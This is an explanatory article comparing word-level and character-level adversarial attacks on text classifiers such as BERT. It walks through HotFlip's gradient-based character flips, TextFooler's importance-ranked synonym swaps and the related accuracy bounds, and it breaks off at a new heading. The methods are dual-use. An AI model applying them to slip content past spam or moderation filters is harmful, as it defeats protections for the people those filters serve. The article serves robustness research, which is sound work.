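# Are word-level adversarial attacks on text harder to craft than character-level ones, and what would that show about robustness?

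## What the two kinds of attack change, and what "harder" can mean

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, or a positive or negative film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Small changes to the input can make such a network choose the wrong label even when a human reader would still choose the right one. An adversarial attack deliberately searches for such changes, and the model under attack is called the victim model. Spammers can use these attacks to get past filters, but researchers run them mostly to measure how much a model's accuracy on ordinary test data overstates its reliability.

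A character-level attack inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps single characters. A word-level attack replaces whole words, usually with near-synonyms, so it is also called synonym substitution. Some attacks paraphrase whole sentences, but the dispute about difficulty is mostly about characters and words. A common claim is that word-level attacks are harder to craft because a new word must fit the meaning and grammar of the sentence, while a reader can usually understand a word despite a typo. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as a successful attack and what "harder" means.

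### One review, four changes

A reader would call this review positive: "The recut film is now good." Here are four ways to alter it, each with its edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original into the altered version.

| Altered review | Level of the change | Edit distance | Label a reader gives |
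|---|---|---|---|
| The recut film is now goood. | character | 1 | positive |
| The recut movie is now good. | word | 5 | positive |
| The recut film is not good. | character | 1 | negative |
| The recut film is now bad. | word | 3 | negative |

If a classifier labels the "goood" or "movie" version negative, it is wrong, and the attacker has a valid adversarial example, meaning an altered text that fools the model, that people still give the original label, and that meets any other conditions the attacker has accepted. The classifier is right to label the "not good" or "bad" version negative, but a program that only checks whether the predicted label has changed will count a negative label as a success in all four cases.

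So a change at either level can preserve the label or reverse it. Edit distance is a poor guide to which has happened, since the harmless synonym takes five edits and the typo that reverses the label takes one. A simple check guards against such typos. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) accepts a character change only if the resulting string is not already a word in the vocabulary, which rules out turning "now" into "not".

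Word-level attacks replace one real word with another, so no simple rule stops them from changing "good" to "bad". Attackers instead list the replacements they may try at each position and hope that the list contains only near-synonyms. Even with good lists, a series of swaps between close neighbours can turn praise into condemnation. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took lists of close neighbours for a vocabulary of 50,000 words and linked neighbours of neighbours into groups. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". To prevent such chains, they measured every replacement against the original sentence and did not allow the same word to be replaced twice.

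### An attack is a search under constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the definition that makes the two levels comparable. Let $F$ be the victim model and $x$ a text that it classifies correctly. The attacker searches for an altered text $x'$ that satisfies

$$G(F, x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_1(x, x') = \dots = C_n(x, x') = 1.$$

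Here $G$ is the goal. For a classifier the goal is usually any wrong label, or sometimes one particular wrong label. Each $C_i$ is a constraint, a condition that the altered text must meet to count. The constraints come in four kinds:

- Meaning. The altered text must mean the same as the original. This mostly serves to keep the correct label fixed, but the two can separate: replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning of a sentence and changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.
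- Grammar. The alteration must not introduce errors such as "The recut film are now good."
- Overlap with the original. The two texts must share most of their characters, for instance by staying within a maximum edit distance.
- Not looking altered. A reader should not suspect tampering. Putting "gonna" into a Shakespeare sonnet keeps the sense and gives the game away.

Which constraints matter depends on the attacker's situation. Someone trying to slip a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, while someone distributing an illegal document to willing readers may need it only to be readable. Synonym attacks aim to satisfy all four kinds of constraint. Character attacks give up on grammar, since a misspelling is always an error, and aim for the other three, relying on the reader to recognise the intended word. Much of the intuition that word-level attacks are harder comes from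 this difference. If the text had to be free of spelling errors, nearly every character-level attack would fail.

The two levels also search very different spaces. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, define the character-level space as every text within edit distance $k$ of the original, and call a model $k$-robust at a text if its prediction is the same on all of them. For a text of $|S|$ characters and an alphabet of $|\Gamma|$ symbols, the number of texts one edit away is at most

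$$(|\Gamma| + 1)(2|S| + 1).$$

The sample review has 27 characters, so with an alphabet of 30 symbols there are at most $31 \times 55 = 1{,}705$ single edits. The 55 is the number of slots where an edit could go, made up of the 27 characters and the 28 gaps before, between and after them. The 31 is the number of options for each slot, which are the 30 symbols and leaving it empty. With two edits, the maximum rises to about three million.

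At word level, the number of possible versions of a text is the number of options for each word, multiplied together. If each of the review's six words had eight neighbours, then counting the option of leaving a word alone, there would be $9^6 = 531{,}441$ versions. In practice, words like "the" and "is" would have no acceptable neighbours, so the true figure would be far smaller. The number grows exponentially with length. For the film reviews in the widely used IMDB collection, which can run to hundreds of words, Jia and colleagues put the median number of permitted versions at $10^{31}$. These figures don't measure how many of the permitted texts fool a model, or how many a reader would accept.

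### What the attacker can see

Searching $10^{31}$ texts one by one is impractical, so an attacker needs a way to find promising changes, and the available methods depend on access to the model. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For text attacks, the useful part of this knowledge is the gradient, a set of numbers that measure how fast the model's error would rise if each part of the input changed slightly. The gradient can only estimate the effect of replacing a letter or word, because text has no intermediate steps between, for example, "o" and "p". However, one forward run of the model and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all replacements.

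In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works from its outputs. Each run of the model on a trial text is a query, and scoring every single-character edit of the sample review exactly might take 1,705 queries. A query is more informative if it returns the model's confidence rather than only a label. If "goood" lowers the confidence from 98% to 80%, the attacker learns that this is a promising word to edit. With only a label, the attacker can't tell whether an edit is helping until the label flips. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, where the attacker knows, say, the architecture but not the parameters.

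Many black-box attacks at both levels rank the positions in the text by how much each one affects the output, then try replacements at the most important ones. This makes a fair comparison easier, because one can hold access and search method roughly fixed and vary only the level. Comparing a gradient-guided attack at one level with blind guessing at the other would mostly measure the advantage of gradients over guessing.

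### Success rates and three kinds of accuracy

The usual score for an attack is the attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a fooling text}}{\text{all correctly classified inputs under attack}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 180 of 200 test reviews correctly, and an attack fools it on 135 of those 180. The attack success rate is $135/180 = 75\%$. The classifier still gets 45 of the original 200 right, so its accuracy under attack is 22.5%. This differs from 100% minus 75% because the 20 reviews it got wrong from the start count against its accuracy but are left out of the success rate. Accuracy under attack is the accuracy on unaltered text times one minus the success rate: $0.90 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.225$. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports one minus the success rate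 beside an accuracy computed over all inputs, and warns that the denominators differ.

Accuracy under attack describes the model against one particular search. Robust accuracy is the more demanding quantity: the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For long texts no one can compute it directly, because of the $10^{31}$ versions, and so researchers trap it between two numbers they can compute:

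$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters the correct prediction. It cannot exceed robust accuracy, but it can fall well below it, because the proofs rest on conservative bounds that may be too loose to show that a model withstands every permitted change, even when it does. Accuracy under attack cannot be lower than robust accuracy, since a text that fools the model shows it is not robust on that input, but it can be higher, because a better search might have succeeded where the attack failed.

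Jia and colleagues tested a convolutional network (an older and fairly simple type of neural network) on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with word substitutions as the permitted changes. They report certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound. After ordinary training, the bounds were 0.1% and 7.9%, so robust accuracy was very low. After training designed to make proofs possible, the bounds were 74.2% and 75.0%, which leaves little uncertainty. When the researchers added randomly altered reviews to the training data, the bounds were 0.3% and 35.2%, so the model might be right under every permitted change on about a third of the reviews, or on almost none.

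The ordering can also be used to check reported accuracies. *SAFER* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB for a defended version of BERT, a language model that many of these experiments attack. No word-substitution attack limited to the same candidate sets can therefore lower that model's accuracy below 87.35%. The undefended BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under attack. If someone measured 60% on the defended model, either the proof would contain an error or the attack would have used substitutions outside the candidate sets.

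Leaving the permitted set is a real possibility, and it breaks the right-hand inequality. Suppose one cares about robust accuracy over valid changes only, those that leave the reader's label alone, and suppose that 60 of the 135 successes in the example above were of the "good" to "bad" sort. The attack still reports 22.5%. But the model was right about those 60 altered texts. Moving them back gives 105 correct reviews out of 200, or 52.5%, and an attack success rate of about 42% where the report had 75%. The model's true robust accuracy over valid changes might be 45%, twice what was meant to be its upper bound. (It could be lower than 52.5% because an attack that stops at an invalid text may have missed a valid one further on.)

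This happens in practice. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed people the output of nine word-level attacks, and 28.14% of the labels people gave disagreed with the original label. Some of that is ordinary human error, since the same people disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of unaltered texts. The remaining gap of about 17 percentage points is large enough to matter for any success rate calculated without checking whether people still give the original label.

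The left-hand inequality has a similar limitation. If a proof covers only a list of synonyms, a valid rewording outside that list could still fool the model. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound only for the changes the proof covers.

### What "harder to craft" can mean

The claim that word-level attacks are harder could mean that valid examples are scarcer at word level than at character level. This scarcity depends on the model, the texts and the constraints, so a better search method would not change it. Ebrahimi and colleagues mean scarcity when they call their word-level examples "not abundant", having found them for only 2% of the correctly classified sentences they tried. The model may be robust to word changes, or the constraints may be so strict that they allowed hardly any replacements.

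"Harder" could instead refer to search effort, the number of queries or seconds it takes to find an adversarial example where one exists. But search effort depends on the algorithm as much as on the level of attack. Morris and colleagues ran two word-level searches against the same BERT model under the same constraints. One averaged 27 queries and the other 4,432, with success rates of 10.6% and 12.0% respectively. Such a large gap between two word-level searches could easily hide a difference between word-level and character-level attacks, or create the appearance of one.

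Or the claim could be about the effort of checking that a candidate is valid once the search has produced it. Here the two levels do seem to differ in kind. A computer can measure edit distance and look a string up in a dictionary almost instantly, and those two tests catch a good share of the bad typos. But a reader has to judge whether "sappy" is a fair substitute for "romantic". Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 378 participants to assess a little over 3,000 texts, including originals, and their nine attacks had produced 25,283 successes. Some of this checking can be automated. Attackers commonly compare numerical representations of the two sentences, and *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses GPT-4 as a judge alongside people. But someone has to test whether an automatic check agrees with human readers before its results are worth much,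 so some of the human work remains.

An attack can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another, even on the same model and the same reviews. Valid word swaps might be rare but quick to find if the search ranks positions well. A search might also be fast only because nobody checks its results. Many published disagreements look less like contradictions once one asks which quantity each side measured. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) states that word-level attacks usually do well on both efficiency and the quality of the examples, which is mainly a claim about search but also one about validity. Abad Rocamora and colleagues object that such attacks are prone to change what a sentence means, a problem with validity that a fast search doesn't address. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) criticizes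 character-level attacks for spoiling the grammar and being easy to defend against. That may well be so, but these criticisms concern which constraints to impose and how an attack fares against a defence, and a typo that a spelling corrector would catch can still be very easy to craft.

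## The case that word-level attacks are harder

Ebrahimi and colleagues made an early and explicit case that word-level attacks are harder by running one attack method, HotFlip, at both levels. It fooled a character-level news classifier 98% of the time, but against a word-level classifier of film reviews it produced adversarial examples for only 2% of the sentences. The researchers concluded that word swaps pose less of a threat.

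### How HotFlip chooses a change

HotFlip is a white-box attack, so it can use the victim model's gradient. The network receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot per symbol of the alphabet, holding a 1 in the slot for that character and 0 everywhere else. With an alphabet of just a, b and c, the letter "b" is $(0, 1, 0)$, and changing it to "c" means adding $(0, -1, 1)$. Ebrahimi and colleagues call replacing one character with another a flip. A flip from $a$ to $b$ at position $i$ adds a vector $\vec{v}$ to the representation of the whole text, with $-1$ in the old character's slot at that position, $+1$ in the new character's slot, and 0 everywhere else.

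Let $J(x, y)$ be the model's loss on text $x$ with correct label $y$. For a classifier this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The gradient holds one slope for every slot at every position. To a first approximation, the flip changes the loss by

$$J(x + \vec{v}, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; \nabla_x J(x, y)^{T} \cdot \vec{v} \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}^{(b)} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}^{(a)}.$$

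Only two slopes remain after the multiplication, because $\vec{v}$ is zero everywhere else. After one forward and one backward pass, the attacker can estimate the effect of every possible flip with one subtraction each, and then take the flip with the largest result.

Suppose a model gives the review "The recut film is now good." a 90% probability of being positive. Its loss is $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.105$. Here are four flips with invented slopes:

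| Flip | Result | Slope for new letter | Slope for old letter | Estimated rise in loss | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d to f in "good" | goof | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 | no, a real word |
| d to x in "good" | goox | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | yes |
| m to n in "film" | filn | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 | yes |
| m to e in "film" | file | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | no, a real word |

The rule against producing vocabulary words removes "goof", which leaves "goox" as the best flip. If the estimate were exact, the loss would rise to 1.305 and the probability of "positive" would fall to $e^{-1.305}$, or about 27%. But the estimate assumes the loss changes linearly from the original text, and a whole letter is a large change. When the attacker runs the model on "goox", the loss might turn out to be 0.6, which still leaves a 55% probability of "positive", so the attacker would need a second flip.

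To find a good combination of flips, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each flip and adds the new estimate to the old one. It uses a beam search, which keeps the $b$ best texts at each step, where a greedy search would keep only one. A flip that looks mediocre alone can therefore still be part of the best combination found. For $r$ flips, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward ones. Scoring every candidate exactly would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes, where $L$ is the number of characters in the text and $|V|$ is the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, nine flips, 98 characters and 30 symbols, HotFlip needs about 90 forward passes, compared with about 265,000 for exact scoring. The attacker must still repeat the search for every text, and *White-to-Black* (2019) lists among HotFlip's main drawbacks that it learns nothing from one text that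 would help with the next.

Ebrahimi and colleagues treat insertions and deletions the same way, as sequences of flips. To turn "good" into "goood", the "d" becomes an "o" and the blank after the word becomes a "d". Longer sequences have longer vectors and would tend to get larger estimates, so they divide each estimate by the vector's length, $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips.

The derivation works for words as well as letters. If each slot stands for a word in the vocabulary, the same subtraction estimates the effect of every word swap. So HotFlip supports a case for word-level difficulty that has little to do with how much computation the search takes. The estimates may well be rough. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared such estimates with the true effects of swapping tokens (the words or word pieces a model reads) and found that the gradient ranked the best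 swap first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Restricting the attack to near-synonyms ought to help, though, because their vectors lie close to the original word's, so the straight-line estimate covers a shorter distance. An attacker can also try every word on such a short list.

### The results at each level

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran the character-level experiment on AG News, a collection of news items divided equally among four classes (World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology). It has 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM, a network that builds a vector for each word from its characters and then processes those vectors in order. The network misclassified 8.27% of unaltered items. The attack used beam search with a width of 10 and could change up to 10% of an item's characters.

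On the full test set, using only flips, the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time against the undefended model. If that rate covers only items the model first got right, accuracy fell from about 92% to under 2%. In one published example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about Soweto's hundredth birthday moves the model from 57% confidence in World to 95% in Science/Technology. The model's initial confidence in the right answer was low in that example, but the attack also worked when success required at least 90% confidence in a wrong label. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, with insertions and deletions also allowed, it met that threshold on more than 90% of items. When any confidence above 50% was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About four in five of its edits were flips.

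Ebrahimi and colleagues then tested whether people still saw the right topic. They took 600 items that the model classified correctly, altered half of them so that the model misclassified them, and had at least three crowd workers label each one. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. This drop of about 1.8 percentage points is much smaller than the gap of about 17 points that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for word-level attacks, though that study used different texts and participants. The result shows that people can usually still identify the topic, which is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that the edits rarely alter a sentence's meaning. For example, a worker could label the Soweto item as World without working out what "mooP" was.

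At word level the victim was a convolutional network trained to tell positive from negative sentences in SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. A swap had to pass three tests:

- The cosine similarity of the two words' vectors had to exceed 0.8. This measures how nearly the vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
- Both words had to be the same part of speech.
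- The original could not be a stop-word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and the replacement could not be another form of the same word, such as "films" for "film". Both kinds of swap tend to break the grammar.

*OutFlip* (2021) writes the result as the same maximisation as before with conditions attached:

$$\max_{i,\,b} \; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}^{(b)} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}^{(a)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{sim}(w_a, w_b) \ge T, \;\; \text{POS}(w_a) = \text{POS}(w_b).$$

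Under these conditions Ebrahimi and colleagues could create only 41 examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. They print five. "Intriguing" becomes "interesting" and "pleasing" becomes "satisfying", which few readers would object to. In two scathing reviews, "good" becomes "terrific" and "nice" becomes "wonderful", so the attack fools the model by making an ironic compliment stronger. The fifth example is doubtful even with filters this strict. It changes "Culkin exudes none of the charm" to "Culkin infuses none of the charm", which isn't really English, since one infuses something with charm.

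### The argument from meaning and grammar

The reasoning behind the comparison doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Set out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Readers can repair a typo, so a character-level attacker can make many changes without losing the original meaning.
2. Readers cannot restore a word that someone has replaced, so each new word has to carry the right meaning itself.
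3. Grammar ties a word to its neighbours, which rules out many words that have the right meaning.
4. So few swaps are acceptable, and valid adversarial examples are scarcer at word level.

There is good evidence that readers can repair typos, because English spelling is so predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tested this predictability by asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, revealing the right letter after each miss. The person guessed 89 of 129 characters, including spaces, correctly on the first try. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 75% redundant, and noted that the same knowledge of the language lets a proofreader fill in missing or incorrect letters.

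Ebrahimi and colleagues rest their version of the premise on Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy*, Rawlinson found that shuffling the middle letters of words had little or no effect on whether skilled readers understood a text. But HotFlip mostly puts in wrong letters, which are harder to read than the right letters in the wrong order. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) had thirty students read sentences in which about 40% of the words had transposed letters. Reading speed fell from 255 words a minute to 227 when the transposition was inside the word, and to 163 when it was at the beginning. They contrast this with earlier work on substituted letters, where reading took twice as long with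 similar-looking letters inside a word ("pncblem" for "problem"), three times as long with dissimilar ones ("prkylem"), and four times as long with dissimilar letters at the start ("fyoblem"). These substitutions also reduced comprehension, except when the letters were similar-looking and inside the word.

Most of those words have two wrong letters, while HotFlip's published examples have one. But HotFlip selects letters by their effect on the model, regardless of how they look or where they fall in the word. The premise seems safe if it means people can still name the topic of a news item, but it is false if it means they read the altered text as easily as the original.

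The premise about replaced words has a good deal going for it. A reader who meets "goox" can tell that something is wrong, and the three remaining letters narrow down what the word was. A reader who meets "bad" where the writer put "good" has neither advantage, and the surrounding words will seldom make up for it. Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, collected people's guesses for all 2,689 words of 55 passages and found that only 5% of content words were highly predictable. Shannon's results point the same way, since the wrong guesses in his experiment clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables. Once the first letters have settled which word it is, the rest tend to follow. (These experiments mostly tested prediction from what came before. A reader who can also see the rest of the review may do better, for example if a film that is "now bad"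 goes on to receive five stars.)

However, readers don't need to recover the original word if its replacement means the same thing, as when "movie" replaces "film", so the premise doesn't show that word swaps fail. It does show that the attacker has to get the meaning right in advance, whereas a character-level attacker can rely on the reader to correct the misspelling. Concern about preserving meaning predates HotFlip. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) avoids paraphrasing because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and instead adds to the end of the passage a distracting sentence that doesn't contradict the right answer. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly explains HotFlip's two sets of rules by saying that a character-level test measures robustness to typos, while a word-level test makes sense only if the new sentence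 is a paraphrase of the old one.

Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) note in *Prediction in reading* that readers can often predict a word's grammatical class when they can't predict the word itself. In "the boy went outside to fly a kite", few people would guess "fly", but they can be fairly confident that a verb is coming, and a noun there would immediately look wrong. Replacing "kite" with "airplane" also leaves "a airplane", and an attack that changes one word at a time and isn't allowed to change stop-words cannot correct the article.

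The last step is the weakest, because a text can have many acceptable versions even if each word has few acceptable replacements. The options multiply across positions, as they did for the IMDB reviews. The argument makes it plausible that acceptable versions are scarce, but measuring how scarce they are requires an experiment.

### What separates the two experiments besides the unit of change

HotFlip's 98% and 2% would measure the effect of the unit if everything else were equal. Very little else was.

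| | Character level | Word level |
|---|---|---|
| Victim model | CharCNN-LSTM | word-level convolutional network |
| Texts and labels | news items, four topics | film-review sentences, positive or negative |
| Size of the change | up to 10% of characters | one or two words |
| Rule for each change | result is not a vocabulary word | similarity above 0.8, same part of speech, no stop-words or same-word forms |
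| Human check | 300 altered items | none reported |
| Success | 98.16% | 2% |

The difference in edit budget strongly favours the character-level attack. The Soweto sentence has 98 characters, so the attacker may make nine flips. With 30 symbols, there are about $10^{25}$ ways to do so before the vocabulary rule removes some. By contrast, a film-review sentence in which six words have three acceptable replacements each has 18 + 135 = 153 altered versions with one or two swaps. Even the average of 4.18% is one character in 24, which at Shannon's figure of 4.5 letters to a word means a typo in roughly every fourth word if no word gets two.

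The constraints also favour the character-level attack. A rule for typos as cautious as the word-level rules might allow only one per word, only among the inner letters, and only between letters that look alike, but HotFlip imposed no such rule. The word-level rules are also stricter than some tasks require. Changing "optimism" to "gloom" in the Soweto sentence reverses its mood but leaves it in World news, so an attacker who only had to preserve the topic could use swaps that would not be allowed in a film review.

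It is harder to say in which direction the models and datasets skew the comparison. The two networks differ in architecture as well as in the unit they read, and Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that building word vectors from characters makes a model more fragile under small changes. If so, part of the 98% is due to the model attacked and would not carry over to a typo attack on a different kind of model.

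Ebrahimi and colleagues also do not report how many of the SST sentences had any permitted swap. If every sentence had several, the 2% success rate means that the model withstood the attack on nearly all of them. If only one sentence in ten had any, the attack succeeded on a fifth of the sentences it could change, and the filter accounts for most of the failures. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) concludes only that HotFlip under these constraints yields too few examples for large-scale experiments, which follows in either case. The conclusion that word swaps are less of a threat follows only in the first.

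### A comparison with the same model and budget

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, ran something closer to the missing control, although on machine translation. They used one gradient-based attack, on the same models and sentences, with three word substitutions per sentence, and varied only what could replace a word. Under one rule the replacement had to be among the ten words with the nearest vectors. Under the other it had to be the same word with inner letters swapped, such as "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi", and had to fall outside the vocabulary. (Where no swap would do, the attack repeated the last letter.)

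A translation has no single label to flip, so they scored each attack on two things: how similar the altered input remained to the original, and by what percentage the quality of the translation fell. Both use chrF, a measure of how many short character sequences two texts share. If the two scores add up to more than 100, the attack has damaged the output more than the input. These are the results for French to English on two of the models, an older LSTM network that reads whole words and a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that reads word pieces:

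| Model | Replacement | Input similarity | Fall in translation score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, whole words | swapped letters | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |
| LSTM, whole words | nearby word | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| Transformer, word pieces | swapped letters | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |
| Transformer, word pieces | nearby word | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |

Letter swaps scored above 100 for every model and language pair, and nearby-word substitutions never did. This supports the claim that word-level attacks are harder, and the Transformer results suggest why. On that model, word substitutions damaged the translation slightly more than letter swaps, as they also did for German and Czech, but their combined score was lower because they changed the input more. The difficulty there was preserving the meaning, as the argument from meaning would predict.

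This result has two weaknesses. The first is that chrF favours typos, which keep most of a word's characters, over synonyms, which may keep none. Michel and colleagues acknowledge this and report that under METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms, the nearby words preserved the input better in Czech and German, though not in French. They defend chrF because it agreed better with human ratings overall, but its correlation with those ratings was only 0.383 for the swapped letters. The second weakness is the quality of the replacements. One of the nearby words for "pourquoi" ("why") was "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is not a synonym. An attack with better candidate sets might keep more of the meaning and still damage the output.

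Later word-level attacks have much higher reported success rates than HotFlip. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list a success rate of 95.16% for attacks on words and word pieces, but they mark those attacks as failing to preserve meaning.

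## The case that word-level attacks succeed readily

Within months of HotFlip, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reported that word swaps alone fooled a film-review classifier on 97% of the reviews attacked. Other researchers soon reported similar rates against BERT. These results suggest that word substitution is easy, and its supporters also think it is the more practical kind of attack.

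Jin et al. (2019) object in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that misspellings produce unnatural sentences. A well-chosen synonym can keep the text fluent, and a spell-checker won't flag it. Most of these word-level attacks are also black-box, unlike HotFlip.

### Candidates plus a search

Zang, Qi and colleagues, in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, divide a word-level attack into two steps. The attacker first lists candidate substitutes for each word, ideally excluding most invalid texts before the search begins. The attacker then searches combinations of these substitutes for one that fools the model.

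*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* puts this formally. Let $B_i$ be the candidate set for word $x_i$, and let $f(x')$ be the model's score for a wrong label on the altered text $x'$. The attacker wants

$$\max_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x'_i \in \{x_i\} \cup B_i \ \text{ for every position } i.$$

Problems of this type are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. A greedy search, which makes the most useful single swap at each step, is guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best combination if swaps always have diminishing returns. But swaps can reinforce each other. In one example, a swap raised the wrong label's score by 2.9 millionths on its own, and by 4.8 millionths when "cinema" had already replaced another word. The researchers checked 300 texts and found only one in which swaps always had diminishing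 returns.

Finding a combination of word edits that works is less difficult than it sounds, because an attacker can use any combination that changes the label, not just the best one, and a long review may have a great many.

Because the steps are separate, researchers can change one and keep the other. *TextAttack* (2020), a software toolkit, divides the attack by Alzantot and colleagues into parts: a genetic search with 60 texts and up to 20 rounds, a source that offers at most eight candidates per word, and constraints including a 20% cap on the share of words changed. A researcher who wants a faster attack can replace only the search.

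### Where the candidates come from

The oldest source of substitute words is WordNet, a hand-built database of English synonyms. Its entries are fairly safe to use, but there are few of them, and many words, including most proper nouns, have none.

Word vectors offer more candidate replacements. Ordinary vectors place words that appear in similar contexts close together, so "good" is near "bad". An adjustment called counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, so that a word's nearest neighbours are mostly synonyms. Alzantot and colleagues take the eight nearest words and use a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding text.

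Zang and colleagues use sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. HowNet, a hand-built database, describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. One word may replace another if some sense of each has the same sememes and the parts of speech match. They compared the three sources on sentences from SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with two labels. One sentence begins "She breaks the pie dish":

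| Source | Average candidates per word | Candidates for "pie" |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 3.08 | none |
| Counter-fitted vectors with a language model | 3.27 | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake |
| HowNet sememes | 10.97 | cheese, popcorn, ham, cake, pizza and dozens more |

Zang and colleagues regard many of the sememe candidates as appropriate, but whether they are depends on the task. A "ham dish" is no more positive or negative than a "pie dish", so the swap preserves the label in a sentiment task, but it changes the meaning.

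A masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words, can generate candidates that suit the whole sentence. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) run BERT once over the text and take its most likely words at every position. They leave the original word visible because, if they hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might well predict "dog", which is just as fluent but changes the meaning. BERT also doesn't separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they remove antonyms with a dictionary. When BERT splits a rare word into pieces, they combine the candidates for each piece and keep the combinations that the model scores as most fluent.

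### Replacing the most important words first

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn to see how much the model relies on it. If $F_Y(X)$ is the score for the correct label $Y$ on text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without word $w$, then the importance of $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If deleting a word changes the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score to that word's importance score. It then discards stop-words and works through the rest, starting with the most important. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in counter-fitted vectors as possible replacements. It rejects any that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to a sentence encoder, a network that represents a whole sentence as a vector.

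If any remaining candidate fools the model, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word.

Suppose a model gives "The recut film is now good." a 90% score for "positive". (All the scores in this example are invented.) Without "good", the score falls to 35% and the label changes, so the importance of "good" is $(0.90 - 0.35) + (0.65 - 0.10) = 1.10$. Without "film" the score is 82%, and without "recut" it is 86%, which makes their importance 0.08 and 0.04. The other words are stop-words. So the attack begins with "good" and then, with "decent" in place, tries "film":

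| Swap | Checks | Score for "positive" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| good → goodness | wrong part of speech | not queried | rejected |
| good → excellent | passes | 97% | worse than no swap |
| good → nice | passes | 86% | small effect |
| good → decent | passes | 58% | kept |
| film → footage | sentence too different | not queried | rejected |
| film → flick | passes, similarity 0.88 | 39% | fools the model |
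| film → movie | passes, similarity 0.95 | 46% | fools the model, chosen |

The result is "The recut movie is now decent." A reader would still call this positive, though the praise is fainter. The attack used 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and five for the candidates.

Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. On MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

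BERT-Attack uses nearly the same search. It measures each word's importance by replacing the word with a mask symbol instead of deleting it, and it takes its candidate replacements from BERT.

### Evolving a population of texts

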